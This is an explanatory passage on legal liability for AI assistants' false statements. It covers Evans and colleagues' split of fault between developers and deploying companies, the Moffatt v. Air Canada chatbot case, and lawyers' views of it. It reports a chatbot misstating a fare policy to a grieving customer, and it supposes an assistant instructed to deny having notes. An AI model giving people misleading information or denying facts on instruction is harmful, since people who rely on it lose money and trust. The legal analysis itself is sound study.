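Evans and colleagues divide responsibility between the developers who build a system and the principals who instruct it. If the software turns every empty search into "There is no record", the developer is mainly at fault. The fault is mainly the company's if it told the assistant to deny having notes, or let it answer questions about allergies without testing it on them. If an outsider supplied false information that the system had good reason to trust, Evans and colleagues wouldn't call the resulting statement negligent. The assistant can't pay damages or lose its job, so calling its statement negligent mostly means that somebody should have prevented it.

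The Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Civil Resolution Tribunal, 2024) concerned a chatbot whose answer contradicted a page on the airline's own website. Jake Moffatt visited the site in November 2022, on the day his grandmother died. The chatbot told him that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue, even if he had already travelled. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to the page, which said that the policy didn't apply to requests made after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets to Toronto and back, and Air Canada later refused him the reduced fare.

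To succeed, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that he reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information given by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything there. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct information was on the linked page. The tribunal answered that customers had no reason to think one part of the site more trustworthy than another, and shouldn't have to check them against each other. It ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

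The tribunal asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, not what the chatbot believed or whether it had access to the page. The result would have been the same whether the chatbot searched the website and missed the page, retrieved it and got it wrong, or never used it. The decision doesn't show which of these happened, because Air Canada gave no information about what kind of chatbot it was.

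Lawyers disagree about how much the decision matters. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024) calls it a milestone, but an incremental one because earlier law had dealt with people's liability for pre-programmed tools. Hedley's message to a mailing list for lawyers, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), calls it a low-level decision that analyses the problem rather superficially. It was a small claim, and Moffatt had no lawyer. Air Canada was the only respondent, so the tribunal didn't have to decide how to divide the loss between a company that deploys a chatbot and the developer that supplies it.
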